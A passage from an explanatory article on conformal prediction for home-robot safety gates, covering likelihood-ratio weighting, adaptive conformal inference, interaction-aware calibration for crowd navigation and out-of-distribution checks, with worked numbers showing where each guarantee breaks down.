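If the manufacturer knows how the new home differs, it can give more weight to the calibration episodes that resemble it. Lee and colleagues credit this extension of conformal prediction to a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and colleagues. Each episode gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the new home / probability of x in the calibration data

where x is everything the model receives as input. This is called the likelihood ratio. The method normalises the weights, assigns the new case's own weight to an infinite score, and finds the threshold as before.

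Suppose a child is present in 50 of 1,000 independent calibration episodes, but in half of the episodes in a family's home. If nothing else differs, each child episode gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 and each adult episode gets 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53, which add up to 1,000 across the calibration set. When a child is present in the home, the infinite score gets 10 / 1,010 of the total weight, so the bound is infinite for any target miss rate below about 1%. Without weighting, the bound would be finite for targets as low as 1 in 1,001.

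The loss of data also makes the threshold less precise. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 190. The manufacturer's 1,000 recorded episodes therefore provide about as much information as 190 episodes from the right mixture.

If the calibration data included no children, the ratio would be infinite and there would be no examples of children to reweight. The method needs overlap, meaning that everything that can happen in the new home has some chance of appearing in the calibration data.

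It also needs the correct ratios. A family can say how often a child is in the kitchen, but nobody can say how much more likely a particular camera image is in their kitchen than in the test homes. Developers could estimate these ratios by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, but errors in the estimates would cause errors in coverage that the conformal guarantee doesn't account for.

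Finally, the method assumes that only the inputs change and that the same input still leads to the same range of outcomes. A freshly waxed floor breaks this assumption if it looks like the unwaxed one. So does a child who looks and stands like the children in the recordings but has learned to grab the gripper.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive conformal inference does not require anyone to know how the home differs. It starts with the desired miss rate α and changes a working rate αₜ after every step:

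αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how quickly the method reacts. A lower αₜ gives a wider bound. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the values Cao and Bansal chose for their filter in September 2026, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. If αₜ falls to zero, the bound becomes infinite, so no more misses can occur until αₜ rises again.

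These rules lead to a limit that holds for any sequence of events, with no assumption of exchangeability. After T steps,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

With the filter's values, the right side is 17/T, so after 300 steps (20 seconds at 15 steps a second) the average miss rate is within 5.7 percentage points of 20%.

The limit works in both directions, which is awkward for a safety function because during a quiet period αₜ keeps rising and the bound keeps shrinking until misses return. After weeks in which nothing has gone wrong, a household would have a looser gate when a visitor's child runs in. The average miss rate could meet its target even if every miss happened with a child nearby.

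With a very low target, a single miss can keep the bound infinite for hours. If the target were one in a million and λ stayed the same, a miss would lower αₜ by about 0.05, and each later step would raise it by only 0.00000005. The bound would stay infinite for a million steps, or about 18.5 hours at 15 steps a second. A gate would stay closed for that time and could then reopen even if the cause of the miss remained.

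Cao and Bansal's filter searches for the least safe state within a radius around each prediction. That radius is the bound, and a miss means that the next observed state was outside it. An infinite radius would include states that make no physical sense, so Cao and Bansal cap it using calibration recordings. They used 30 recordings for the arm that threw a tomato into a bin.

The cap weakens the guarantee. Once the radius can no longer grow, the filter can miss at every step, however low αₜ falls. Cao and Bansal prove that for a new run exchangeable with the calibration recordings,

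P(share of misses ≤ α + α_traj + r) ≥ 1 − α_cal

where r is the right side of the previous limit. The other two terms come from the cap, which is set so that at least a share 1 − α_cal of runs exceed it in at most a share α_traj of their steps. On the real arm both were 0.25. For a 20-second run, the theorem therefore promises that in at least three runs out of four, no more than 51% of steps are misses.

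This is too weak to justify a looser limit, and the filter's measured rescues are better evidence for it. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They add that the filter's recovery movements can break exchangeability if the calibration recordings don't include any such movements. The method was meant to cope with shift, but its theorem requires no shift between recordings and use.

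The update rule also requires a record of whether each case was a miss. The filter gets this from the next camera image, a fifteenth of a second later. A drawer gate gets no such feedback while it is closed. If the software counts cases from that period as successes, αₜ rises each time and the gate eventually reopens without any new evidence. The fridge door can also hide a hand from the camera just as the prediction goes wrong.

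### People who react to a faster robot

A gate changes the conditions its calibration depends on. Suppose a manufacturer records how people move around an arm at 0.25 m/s and uses the recordings to justify running it at 1 m/s. At the higher speed, some people step back and others hesitate halfway through a reach. After a few months, people may lean across the arm because it has always stopped. New recordings at 1 m/s would give a new bound, which would change how the arm moves and so change how people behave again.

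*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes this feedback in the calibration for a robot that moves through a crowd.

1. It predicts where people will walk and plans a route as if the predictions were exact.
2. It simulates how people would react to that route, and measures the prediction errors in the simulation.
3. It uses conformal prediction to turn the errors into a safety radius around each predicted position.
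4. It plans a new route that respects these radii, then returns to the second step until the route settles or it reaches a set number of rounds.

The researchers compared this with radii calibrated in advance on simulated crowds without a robot, and with an adaptive method that updates its radii during the run. They tested each method in 100 simulated runs among ten people.

| Calibration | Coverage over 1.25 seconds | Runs without a collision that reached the goal | Average time |
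|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, without the robot | 85% | 99% | 11.4 s |
| Adaptive, stricter version | 91% | 98% | 11.7 s |
| Simulated reactions to the planned route | 93% | 98% | 11.1 s |

Ignoring the robot's influence lowered coverage by eight percentage points but did not lead to more collisions here, perhaps because the simulated people also avoided the robot. All three coverage averages exceed the nominal minimum of 75%, which follows from a 5% miss rate at each of five prediction steps.

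The adaptive method's guarantee holds only over the long run, so the method needs a warm-up period that a short encounter doesn't provide. It also calibrated on only the last 7.5 seconds of data. With five people instead of ten, it had less data, and its coverage fell below 75% in a notable number of runs. A kitchen usually has one or two people in it, so the method would probably have even less data there.

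Huang and colleagues prove that, provided the route has settled, the interaction-aware method keeps clear of all N people for T prediction steps with probability at least 1 − αNT. With ten people, five steps and α = 0.05, this bound is −1.5, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the tested settings. A 99% guarantee would require a miss rate α of one in 5,000 at each step, and it would cover only the next 1.25 seconds.

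The simulator is the harder problem. In the experiments, the same model of human behaviour controlled both the people in the robot's simulations and the people it met. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of a single round of simulation to this match, and they expect real people to require more rounds. A home robot would need a model of how a particular family reacts to a fast arm. Developers can't learn that from recordings of a slow arm, and they shouldn't test a fast one near people. They could use a padded arm that is harmless at full speed, or raise the speed in small steps and recalibrate after each. Each step would still cause a distribution shift of unknown size, though probably a smaller one than going straight to full speed.

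### Adding an out-of-distribution check

Keeping the gate closed whenever the input looks unfamiliar can help considerably, because the guarantee then has to hold only for familiar cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes in a new home involve something absent from the calibration data, and a detector flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 familiar episodes. Of the 820 episodes that pass, ten are unfamiliar, or 1.2%. If the bound fails in every unfamiliar episode, those that pass add about 1.2 percentage points to the miss rate, compared with ten without the detector.

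That may be acceptable for a research target of 5%, but the ten remaining episodes alone exceed a target of one in a million by a factor of about 12,000. The manufacturer would also have to calibrate on familiar episodes that pass the check, as with the drawer gate. It could not know the detector's 90% success rate without examples of what the new home contains.

The check examines only inputs, but coverage also depends on what follows them. This is why ensemble disagreement did not reveal the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's simulation, and why the motion predictor's monitors caught almost none of its wrong forecasts. A changed reaction to a faster arm can be just as hard to detect, because a person who now leans closer may still be in a posture that is common in the calibration data.

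If developers leave the detector as it was on the day of sale, slow changes such as a rearranged kitchen or a growing child will cause more and more false closings. If the software updates the detector with recent images, the gate will open again, but those images don't show how far the arm would have lurched or where a person would have moved under the looser limit. The detector would then classify the new conditions as familiar before anyone had calibrated the bound for them.
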